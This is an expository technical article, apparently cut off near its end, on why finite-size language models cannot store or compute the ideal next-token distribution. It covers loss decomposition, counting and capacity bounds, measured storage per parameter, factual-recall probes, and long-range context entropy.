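# Why a neural network of finite size cannot store or compute the full distribution of human text

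## The ideal next-word predictor and the network that approximates it

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Training on trillions of words of human writing adjusts the constants in those operations, called parameters. In principle, the correct prediction for any passage is the set of probabilities with which people would continue it. A network of fixed size can only approximate these probabilities, because it has too few parameters to store them for every passage and, for some passages, performs too little computation to work them out.

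### Tokens and the chain rule

Models read text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as typical fragments. Byte-pair encoding, the common way to build a vocabulary of tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, run the procedure on the string "abcababc". The pair "ab" is the most frequent, so it becomes the token "d" and the string shrinks to "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes "e", which leaves "ede". The procedure yields vocabularies of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens when applied to large collections of text.

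The next-token distribution is the probability of each possible next token given all the text before it. After "The food was", to borrow an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), words such as "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" should all get a fair share. An autoregressive model turns these distributions into a probability for a whole text by multiplying them, one token after another:

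$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose each word is one token, one text in a thousand opens with "Dogs", "chase" follows that opening 2% of the time, and "cats" follows "Dogs chase" 30% of the time. The probability that a text begins with "Dogs chase cats" is 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.3, or six in a million. (A real model also gives a probability to the text ending at each point, which would add one more factor.) This multiplication rule is exact, so a predictor that gave exactly the right distribution for every next token would also give exactly the right probability for every sentence, proof and novel. This hypothetical predictor is the ideal predictor, however much computation it would need.

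### The loss, and the part of it that training can lower

During training, the network predicts the next token at each position of a real text. If it gave probability q to the token that actually came next, the penalty is log₂(1/q) bits. For a model with the figures above, the penalties for "Dogs chase cats" total about 10.0 + 5.6 + 1.7 = 17.3 bits, or 5.8 bits per token. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce it.

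Write p for the true next-token distribution in some context and q for the model's. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, split the expected loss as follows:

$$\underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{q(w)}}_{\text{expected loss}}=\underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{p(w)}}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence}}$$

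The entropy depends only on p, so changing the network cannot change it. It measures how much human writers vary at this point in the text. Training can reduce only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Arora and Goyal also call excess entropy. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

Suppose people continue "The food was" with "delicious" half the time and with "expensive" and "bland" a quarter of the time each. The ideal predictor's average loss equals the entropy of this distribution, 1.5 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.58 bits, less than a tenth of a bit higher. A model that gives "delicious" 90% and the other two words 5% each has an average loss of 2.24 bits. It correctly ranks "delicious" first, but its loss is much higher because half the time the next word is one to which it gave only 5%.

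At the other extreme, the entropy can be zero, which makes all of the loss avoidable. Arora and Goyal use a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd made famous, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Human readers are certain that "they" are the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and divides its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators, its loss is one bit, all of it excess.

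That example relies on a human to supply the true distribution, because a corpus records only which words occurred, not how probable they were. The entropy of the text is still no higher than the loss of the best available model. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among the models it compares, about 0.71 bits per byte of text, as a rough estimate of the entropy of its test texts, though the true entropy could be lower by an unknown amount.

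### What "the distribution of human text" refers to

Baptista and colleagues suggest thinking of p as determined by all the text that now exists on Earth, in print or online. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) similarly describes the probability of a sequence as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length. Under both definitions, a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct, so common misspellings and popular falsehoods have fairly high probabilities.

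A literal count over existing text, though, gives absurd results for long contexts, because almost any full page of prose occurs only once. The "true" next-token distribution after such a page would put all the probability on the one word that followed it, and a page nobody has written yet would have no distribution. Aboulalaâ objects to using the training corpus itself as the model because any new text would get probability zero, and the same objection applies to using all existing text. So the target has to be the process that produced the text, including what the same writers could have written instead. Nobody has direct access to that process. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) calls it the "human language model" and treats it as a hypothetical construct, with trained networks as a proxy.

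Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, separates three distributions. The first is the full process, in which the next word depends on the text so far and on everything unwritten, such as the facts, the writer's intentions, and who is in the room. The second is the text-only distribution, which averages the first over those unwritten circumstances, weighting each by its probability given the text. The third is the distribution the trained model computes. From here on, "the distribution of human text" means the text-only distribution, and the ideal predictor is the one that matches it.

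A network is trained on only a sample of human text. Meta's Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as Baptista and colleagues report, while the web contains an estimated 3,100 trillion tokens of human-written text. Developers also filter and rebalance the sample, which somewhat changes the distribution the network learns to approximate. They usually then train the network further, on selected examples or with rewards for responses that people prefer, and the aim is no longer to match human text. This later training changes the values of the parameters but ordinarily not the shape of the network, so limits that follow from the network's size still apply.

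### Missing context and missing computation

A predictor can be unsure of the next token because the preceding text does not determine it, or because the text does determine it but the predictor cannot work it out.

Corielli gives a minimal example of missing context. A text consists of 0s and 1s. Under one regime the symbols strictly alternate, under the other each symbol is a fair coin flip, and nothing in the text states which regime applies. Suppose the symbols so far have alternated, and this makes the alternating regime 80% probable. The ideal text-only predictor then gives the alternating symbol a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the symbols are actually coin flips, the right probability is 0.5 and the predictor is badly overconfident. But 0.9 is the correct average over what the text leaves open, so a larger network or more computation would not improve it without evidence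 from outside the text. In Corielli's model, a signal that points to the coin makes the coin regime more probable than the alternating one only if the signal is right more than 80% of the time.

A model can also miss context because it does not look back far enough. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. If a model sees only the last few words, it has no information about the bar, and "three course menu" becomes a reasonable continuation. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) derives the extra loss that even the best possible predictor has when restricted to the last *l* tokens. It equals the entropy of the next token given those tokens minus its entropy given the whole history.

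*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) illustrates missing computation with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The entropy of a correct continuation is zero, apart from small choices of format, so the ideal predictor would put all its probability on the right digits. A network that cannot factor the number has to spread its probability over candidates. If it can narrow the first factor down to a thousand equally plausible values, its loss on that factor is about ten bits, all of it in excess of the ideal predictor's loss.

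*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures this second kind of uncertainty by considering all programs that run within a time limit T and selecting the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The length of that description is the length of the program plus the bits still needed to encode the data with its help. Those remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy. They can never fall below the true entropy, for the same reason that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, but they can be far above it. For example, a program without enough time to factor a number needs about as many bits to encode the digits of one of the number's prime factors as it would need for random digits.

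### One run of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close variants. A forward pass is one run of the network, from input text to next-token distribution. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the network's width. The vectors then go through a stack of layers.

The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. If h_k is the vector at position k, an attention step in the notation of Baptista and colleagues, restricted to the current and earlier tokens as left-to-right prediction requires, is

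$$h_k\leftarrow h_k+\sum_{l\le k}a_{kl}\,V h_l,\qquad a_{kl}=\frac{\exp\langle Qh_k,Kh_l\rangle}{\sum_{j\le k}\exp\langle Qh_k,Kh_j\rangle}$$

Q, K and V are tables of parameters. For each position k, the weights a_kl add up to one and determine how much k takes from each position l, so a pronoun can draw heavily on the name it refers to. Next, a small neural network processes the vector at each position separately. Rescaling steps in between keep the numbers in a manageable range. The resulting vectors go to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own parameters.

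After the last layer, the vector at the final position is the only information about the context that the network uses to predict the next token. Aboulalaâ puts its length at about a thousand to ten thousand numbers. The network takes the inner product of this vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. A normalized exponential function then turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one.

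The computer can process all positions in a layer at once, but it cannot start a layer until the one below has finished. The number of layers is set by the design and grows more slowly than the number of parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) lists a model with 73 million parameters, 10 layers and a width of 640, and another with 6.8 billion parameters, about ninety times as many, but only 40 layers and a width of 3,584. The paper's formula for the computation in a forward pass is essentially the computation in one layer times the number of layers, plus a little for the steps at either end. It depends on the length of the text and the dimensions of the network, not on the difficulty of the prompt. In the 40-layer model, "The capital of France is" and a prompt about prime factors therefore pass through the same layers and get the same amount of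 arithmetic if they have the same number of tokens.

A transformer of this kind is a bounded predictor: it has a fixed number of parameters and a fixed limit on computation per token.

### Where a trained model falls short of the ideal

Statisticians usually divide the error of a learned predictor into three parts, which *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) sets out in general form. Generalisation error comes from training on a finite sample. Optimisation error arises when training stops at parameters worse than the best available, and Aboulalaâ notes that nothing guarantees that training a language model will find the best ones. Approximation error would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training, because no setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution. Aboulalaâ takes this to be the normal situation, in which the most training can do is find the closest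 distribution the network can represent.

For the present subject, approximation error needs one more cut. A network may lack the storage to hold the facts and regularities that the true distribution depends on, or it may hold everything relevant and lack the computation per token to derive the answer. That makes four separate reasons for missing the ideal:

- too little data
- too little storage
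- too little computation per token
- training that fails to find good parameters

A finite network is limited in how much it can store and how much it can compute. In practice the two limits are linked, because adding a layer also adds parameters, but they cause errors on different texts. To predict an obscure date of birth, the network must have stored the date, but it doesn't have to calculate anything. Multiplying long numbers takes many steps, even though the rule for multiplication fits in a few lines.

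Measurements of real models do not separate the two. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks with more parameters and one that shrinks with more data. They interpreted the constant, 1.69 nats per token (about 2.4 bits), as the entropy of natural text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points, repeated the fit and got 1.82 nats (about 2.6 bits), with a standard error of 0.03 nats. It traced much of the disagreement to an optimiser that had stopped too early in the original fit. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats per token for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Limited size and limited data each account for about 0.08 nats of that loss.

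The constant is the entropy of text only if ever larger transformers with ever more data would learn the distribution perfectly, an assumption that Arora and Goyal state in a footnote. Without that assumption, the fit does not show that such a model is already within about a tenth of perfection. If some tokens depend on calculations that neither the fitted models nor any larger model built along the same lines can finish in a forward pass, all of these models would have extra loss on those tokens. Adding parameters would not reduce that loss, so the fit would include it in the constant, together with the loss from genuine randomness in the text. The curve therefore cannot show how much of the supposed entropy of text is really missing computation.

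## Why the parameters cannot hold a table of all continuations

Fitted loss curves cannot separate the effects of too little storage from those of too little computation, but a counting argument is enough to limit what a network can store. The ideal predictor could be written as a lookup table with a row for every context, each containing the next-token distribution. Prediction would then require only finding the right row. No network has room for this table when contexts are longer than a token or two.

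### Counting the contexts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ contexts of one token. Each context needs a row of 10⁵ probabilities, so the table has 10¹⁰ entries. A network with a trillion (10¹²) parameters could hold that at one entry per parameter. With two tokens of context, the table has 10¹⁵ entries and no longer fits. With ten tokens, perhaps half a line of print, the table needs a row for each of 10⁵⁰ contexts, which is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

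Nearly all of those contexts are gibberish, such as "lamp of of seventeen the", but a table that left them out would still have too many rows for training to fill. If English carries one bit of information per character (a round figure for illustration), each further character doubles the number of plausible strings, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ plausible passages of 100 characters, or fewer than twenty words. Even at 0.71 bits, the rough estimate from the lowest model loss, there are about 2 × 10²¹. The web holds only about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens of human-written text, so hardly any of these passages exist yet. Training could therefore fill only a tiny fraction of the rows, and the row for a new paragraph would almost always be blank.

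### Counting the functions

A network uses each parameter to make predictions in a great many contexts instead of storing rows one by one, so perhaps a trillion parameters could produce all the right rows. But the number of functions a network can represent is also limited. If a network has W parameters of b bits each, the parameters have 2^(Wb) possible settings, and each setting gives one function from contexts to distributions. The network can therefore represent at most 2^(Wb) functions, whatever its design. For a trillion parameters of 16 bits, a common format, Wb is 1.6 × 10¹³.

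Now count only the crudest functions on ten-token contexts, those that name either "yes" or "no" as the certain next token in each context. There are 2 to the power 10⁵⁰ of them. The share that the network can represent is at most

$$\frac{2^{Wb}}{2^{10^{50}}}=2^{\,1.6\times10^{13}\,-\,10^{50}},$$

which is zero for any practical purpose.

For almost every yes-or-no function on N = 10⁵⁰ contexts, no setting of the parameters would get even 51% of the contexts right, while coin flips would get half. At most 2^(0.9998N) functions agree with a given function on 51% of the contexts or more. The network can represent at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) functions, so at most 2^(0.9998N + 1.6 × 10¹³) functions agree that closely with at least one of them. This is a negligible share of all 2^N functions, because 0.0002N is far larger than 1.6 × 10¹³.

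The counting argument is about patternless functions. Almost all functions are patternless, but the one behind human text may not be, so the argument does not show that a network cannot compute it. For example, the function that continues "a + b =" correctly for every pair of fifty-digit numbers has nearly 10¹⁰⁰ contexts, many more than the table of ten-token contexts, yet the rule for addition takes a few lines. Human text is full of regularities like this, from spelling to the way a character keeps the same name through a novel. People with finite memories wrote it, which also suggests that the process behind it has a description far shorter than a table of all contexts. Counting cannot settle whether that description is short enough for a particular network.

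The counting argument does apply to information that cannot be compressed. The year a small museum opened is nearly incompressible, because nothing else in the text implies it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that storing a founding year takes about nine bits, since the year nearly always falls within a range of about 500 years. The network needs those bits however good it is at everything else, so enough facts of this sort would exceed what its parameters can store.

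### How many contexts a transformer can fit

For transformers in particular there are sharper results. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, define that capacity as the largest number n for which the following holds: given any n different contexts and any n next-token distributions without exact zeros, some setting of the parameters reproduces all n distributions exactly. For a model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens they prove

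$$n\le\frac{k}{\omega-1}.$$

The proof compares the number of parameters with the number of values needed to specify the distributions. A distribution over ω tokens takes ω − 1 values, since the probabilities must add up to one, so n arbitrary distributions take n(ω − 1). The network's output changes smoothly with its k parameters, and a smooth map cannot fill a space that has more dimensions than the one it maps from, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. So if k is less than n(ω − 1), the network can produce almost none of the possible lists of n distributions.

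A model with a trillion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can store a separate next-token distribution for at most about ten million contexts. A hundred novels of 100,000 tokens each contain that many positions.

A transformer with a single layer gets within a constant factor of the bound. In the construction of Madden and colleagues, attention first turns each context into a single number, and for almost any choice of token values, no two contexts get the same number. A layer with at least n neurons then expands these numbers into n linearly independent vectors. The last step solves a system of linear equations for the output parameters. The construction works even if the contexts are not language, and a plain weighted average of the token values works as well as attention, so a perfect fit of this kind does not show that a network has learned anything about how texts continue.

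The bound also holds in two more realistic cases. When the target distributions are frequencies counted in a finite corpus, the limit roughly doubles. When small errors are acceptable, the limit still applies, although the proof shows only that some tolerance exists for each size of network and does not give its value. The bound does not account for overlap between distributions. The distributions after "The food was" and "The meal was" are nearly the same, and a network that treats the two alike does not need another 99,999 numbers for the second. The limit of ten million therefore applies to unrelated distributions, not to the number of contexts of real text that a network can predict well.

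A much smaller network seems to suffice if each context needs only one label, such as the most likely next token. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that about √N parameters are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to memorize a label for each of N sequences. The length of the sequences has almost no effect. For a trillion sequences, this means something like a million parameters.

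A trillion arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a trillion bits, though, and a million parameters can hold them only if each parameter has about a million bits. Kajitsuka and Sato count the bits per parameter separately, as bit complexity, and point out that total storage is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits in each. Their construction also needs on the order of √N layers, while real models have dozens or perhaps a hundred. It assumes that different word vectors lie at least a fixed distance apart; without that assumption, a network needs at least about N/2 parameters. The theorem is good evidence that attention can tell sequences apart with few parameters, but the counting argument still applies to networks with 16-bit parameters.

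### Bits per parameter in trained networks

By the counting argument, a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of information. Training gets nowhere near this.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a network can store. They invented up to 20 million people and randomly chose a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer for each. The employer determined the place of work. Because the choices were random, the 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields, 263 employers and two pronouns give each biography about 48 bits of information, not counting the name. They wrote these facts into English sentences with varying templates, trained networks on them from scratch, and used the accuracy of each network's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits it must contain.

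The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, over a wide range of depths, widths and sizes, when training presented each fact 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, this fell to 1 bit. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. After further training, the networks could also answer questions about the facts, so they had not simply memorized sentences.

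To measure memorization alone, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random, which have no pattern to learn. They measured how much a network had memorized by how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the trained network than without it. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For sixteen small networks, with between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, the average was 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision. Doubling the size of each parameter therefore increased memory by only 9%, so training evidently leaves most of the bits in a parameter unused.

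A third figure is much lower, with capacity growing by 0.785 bits per added parameter. It comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, in which Song and Ye (2026) adapted the random-data test to study grokking, where a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. Each example had four random tokens and a random label, one of 115 possibilities. They trained networks of six widths, with roughly 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, on eight dataset sizes with two random seeds each.

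Song and Ye's training choices probably explain part of this. They used dropout, which randomly switches off a fifth of the signals in part of the network, and strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. Both are standard ways of discouraging memorization. Their code also gave every token the same position, so the networks had little information for distinguishing examples that contained the same tokens in a different order. The paper does not separate the effects of these choices, and it describes its maxima as storage the networks achieved, not as an upper bound for the architecture.

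The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits has more to do with what the tests count. A random string is identical at each pass, and every token adds to the score. In the biographies, the wording changes between presentations, so the network also has to learn the templates and the English around the facts, which the test doesn't count. It also has to link each fact to a name in a way that survives rewording. That makes a lower figure plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the ratio to measure how much capacity usable knowledge takes.

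Each figure therefore depends on the kind of data and the training procedure, and is a lower bound on what the same parameters could hold under a better procedure.

### A budget for a trillion parameters

The table below gives the totals for a network with a trillion parameters at the measured rates. The last column divides each total by 48 bits, the size of one invented biography, not counting the names.

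| Rate (bits per parameter) | Measured on | Total storage | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | random labels, with dropout and weight decay (Song and Ye) | 98 GB | 16 billion |
| 1 | facts presented 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 125 GB | 21 billion |
| 2 | facts presented 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 250 GB | 42 billion |
| 3.6 | random token strings (Morris and colleagues) | 450 GB | 75 billion |

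These are extrapolations, by a factor of more than 100,000 for the random strings, and they assume that the whole network is used only for storage.

Whether a network's storage capacity is large depends on what it has to store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a network with 7 billion parameters, which could store 14 billion bits at their rate, has room for all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They put the two together at 20.5 billion words, so the estimate assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they believe but did not measure. If the estimate is roughly right, a trillion parameters could hold well over a hundred times as much knowledge as those sources contain.

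The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues put the unpredictable part of text at about 2.6 bits per token. At that rate, a network that already had every general regularity of the language would need another 39 trillion bits to reproduce a corpus of 15 trillion tokens word for word. At the most generous rate in the table, the parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, which is enough for less than a tenth of the training text, or about 0.05% of the web.

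In practice, much of a network's capacity goes to information nobody would want to look up. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for each useful one. When training presented each useful fact 100 times, the network stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 1,000 presentations, the loss shrank to a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. A web address at the head of a page might have the same effect, since it lets the network learn which sources are rich in facts.

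### Which facts a network loses first

The training loss is an average over tokens, so storing a fact lowers the loss more when the fact appears more often. Suppose two founding years each take nine bits to store, and one appears 10,000 times in the corpus while the other appears ten times. Storing the common one lowers the total loss over the corpus by up to 90,000 bits, and storing the rare one lowers it by at most 90. A network with limited capacity therefore gets the lowest loss by storing the common facts and leaving out the rare ones.

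Li tested this on models of known size with 1,400 short factual questions, arranged in seven tiers from well known to obscure. Many ask for the founding year of a university, journal or bridge. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research area and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Across 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores between models.

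As models grew, they improved on the easier tiers first. Even small models did well in the easiest tier, so a tenfold increase in size added only 7 points there. It added about 30 points in the fourth tier and 2 in the seventh, where the largest models still failed most questions. Part of this pattern comes from the way Li assigned questions to tiers, which depended on which of six reference models could answer them. Five of those six are also among the 93 models in the fit. Predicting each model's size from a fit to the others gave a typical error of a factor of 1.5, but leaving a reference model out of the fit does not remove its influence on how the questions were sorted.

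For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use. That agrees with the result for the biographies, where a network with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of its parameters per token.

Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones scored no better on these questions about obscure facts than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, scores at equal size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Better methods have evidently made it possible to get more reasoning out of the same number of parameters. If they had done the same for obscure facts, newer models should have scored higher on those questions too. This difference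 is what one would expect if reasoning relies on regularities that have short descriptions and obscure facts have no such descriptions.

Li also uses the relation in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The estimate for GPT-5.5, for example, is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. These estimates are less reliable than the trend, because all their precision comes from the fitted line, and very few of the models used for the fit have a trillion parameters or more. The storage limit alone would require only several thousand parameters, enough to hold 1,400 answers at about nine bits each, or some 13,000 bits.

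The scoring also affects the estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code in the first version of the work did not score the tiers as the text described, and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. The revised version has no penalty, so declining to answer counts the same as not knowing. It estimates 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, released two versions earlier. Li attributes the lower estimate to Opus 4.8 declining more often, not to a smaller network.

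Fame is only a rough guide to which facts a model retains. Citation counts and the h-index, a related measure of a researcher's output, together explain about 35% of the differences in how many models recognize a given computer scientist. Models recognize researchers whose names appear alongside widely used software much more often than their citations would suggest. For well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name in 73% of cases but the right founding year in only 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of mentions of a famous bridge repeat its name, but very few give the year it opened. Journals' founding years are easier for models to recall than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns are harder, perhaps because a town's founding date tends to appear in one paragraph of its history. Li infers from such patterns that recall depends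 on how many documents state the particular fact, though nobody counted the documents.

A network may answer one of these questions wrongly even if it had room for the fact, because the fact appeared too rarely in training for the network to memorize it. This is hard to distinguish from a lack of room because the network's size affects both. In Song and Ye's random-label experiments, the number of passes needed to memorize a dataset grew exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the dataset took up. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes when the data fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A larger network therefore learns a rare fact from fewer mentions, besides having more room for it. Developers may also leave obscure material out of the training data. One commenter on the *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* post doubts that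 training on the most obscure material is worthwhile, and expects that estimates of this kind may increasingly be too low.

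## How the network's width limits memory of the context and the shape of its predictions

The facts stored in the network's parameters are the same for every prompt. The network represents the current text in vectors of d numbers each, which it computes during the forward pass. These vectors must hold everything from the earlier text that affects the next tokens. The output layer then uses only one of these vectors to compute probabilities for a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

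### How far back useful information lies

Around 1950 Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English passages from the characters before it. He concluded that the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a character given the N characters before it, levels off near N = 100. If so, a predictor that remembers only a line or two predicts almost as well as one that remembers more. Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data were consistent with a continuing decline, in proportion to 1/√N.

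In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) repeated the game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, news, stories and poems. On web pages, the average loss per character was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters, a hundred times Shannon's distance. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models had almost the same loss as each other. Results on Wikipedia were similar, but the loss on poems was higher and seemed to level off. About half of the decline comes from tokens that the model predicts with near certainty once it has seen enough of the document.

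Lower loss with more context doesn't prove that text more than 100 characters back is relevant. A model's loss can exceed the true entropy, so the last 100 characters could in principle contain everything relevant, and the models could just use them better after reading more text. But Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters in the raw text, without any model, and found that characters thousands of positions apart still carry a little information about each other. On the web pages, characters ten times farther apart share only about a quarter less information. A chain of short-range dependences can also produce correlations beyond its own range, but in simple models of that kind the correlations weaken much faster with distance.

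De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, explains the slow decline as gradual inference. Each document follows the general grammar of the language with peculiarities of its own, which a reader learns only as they turn up. In the simplest version of the theory, every grammatical rule has a switch that the document sets one way or the other, and the first use of a rule reveals one bit, the setting of its switch. If a text of K tokens has used p(K) different rules, the conditional entropy in bits per token is

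$$H(K)\approx H_\infty+p(K+1)-p(K)$$

New rules appear less and less often, just as the last chapter of a novel introduces fewer new words than the first. In the theory, p(K) grows roughly as K^a with a below one, so the excess over H_∞ shrinks as K^(a−1). For one of the models on web text, the fitted a is 0.36, so a context ten times as long reduces the excess to 23% of its previous value.

The fits are good over several orders of magnitude, but they test little more than the shape of the curve. De Giuli read the data off published graphs, adjusted some fits by hand, and got equally good fits with each rule revealing only a twentieth of a bit. The fitted curves level off at 0.69 bits per character for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry, whereas Scheibner and colleagues think the entropy of web text could fall to zero. For two of the models, the measured loss is still dropping where De Giuli's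 curve has almost flattened, so data up to 10,000 characters cannot determine the limit.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account that derives the entropy of English from the hierarchy of meaning in a text. It models a story as a random division into up to four chunks, each of which divides again until single tokens remain. The uncertainty about where the cuts fall is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the loss of 2.56 that a 70-billion-parameter model had on 925 Reddit stories. However, the theory counts ways of dividing a text rather than choices of words. It also gives a constant entropy rate for long texts, so it doesn't explain why the loss keeps falling as the context grows.

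### What a state of fixed size can carry

Take a text with two halves of N tokens each. The mutual information between the halves is the number of bits by which knowing the first reduces the uncertainty about the second. If h(k) is the conditional entropy of a token given the k − 1 tokens before it, then

$$I_N=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[h(k)-h(N+k)\big]$$

because the k-th token of the second half has k − 1 predecessors for a reader who starts there, and N more for a reader who has also seen the first half. If h levelled off after a line or two, I_N would stop growing, and a memory of fixed size could in principle serve for a text of any length. If h keeps falling as in De Giuli's model, I_N grows as N^a, without limit.

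In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to estimate this shared information in Wikipedia and in books published before 1919. It grew as a power of the text's length over thousands of tokens, but the exponent is uncertain. Hilberg's early estimate was about 0.5, which would make the shared information grow by a factor of about 3.2 when a text becomes ten times as long. A later estimate from compression programs, 0.95, is probably too high and would give a factor of 8.9. De Giuli's fits imply an exponent of at most 0.36, which would give a factor of at most 2.3.

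Correlations between single tokens are a poor guide to how much memory predicting a text requires. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen token throughout. Any two tokens in it determine each other, however far apart they are, yet a predictor has to remember only one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the two halves of the text share about 17 bits of information, however long the text is.

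For a model that reads from left to right, the first half can influence the second only through what the model has kept of it. Chen and colleagues call this the history state and prove that

$$I_N^{\text{model}}\le C\cdot\dim(z)+\log M,$$

where dim(z) is the number of numbers in the state, C is a constant that depends on their precision, and M is the size of the vocabulary. The last term accounts for the most recent token, which the model still has in front of it. A state of fixed size therefore cannot capture mutual information that grows without limit.

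The limit on memory depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba compress the whole past into a state whose size does not depend on the length of the text. A standard transformer keeps the key and value vectors that attention uses for every earlier token in every layer. In the 40-layer model of width 3,584 that Hoffmann and colleagues list, full-width keys and values would take about 287,000 numbers per token. This cache grows in proportion to the text, faster than the shared information under any of the estimates, at least until the text fills the longest context the model accepts. However, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

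Chen and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba models on 4,096-token passages from old books. A 125-million-parameter transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model performed about equally well near the start of the passages, but the transformer did better near the end. A 355-million-parameter transformer began behind a Mamba model more than twice its size and had caught up by the end.

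The bound is probably not the direct cause of this difference. At 2.6 bits per token, a passage of 4,096 tokens contains about 11,000 bits, and even a state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536. Small Mamba models evidently use only part of their capacity, much as trained parameters hold far fewer bits than their format allows. Chen and colleagues also point out that a larger Mamba model can be the more practical choice because Mamba needs fewer computing resources, and that a growing state is necessary for long texts but does not guarantee good predictions.

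### Different prompts give different states

To predict one token, a transformer has to gather what it needs from its cache, however large, into the single vector at the last position. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts lead to different last vectors if the parameters start at random values from a continuous distribution and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. This holds even though attention averages over positions and a novel has far more tokens than the vector has numbers.

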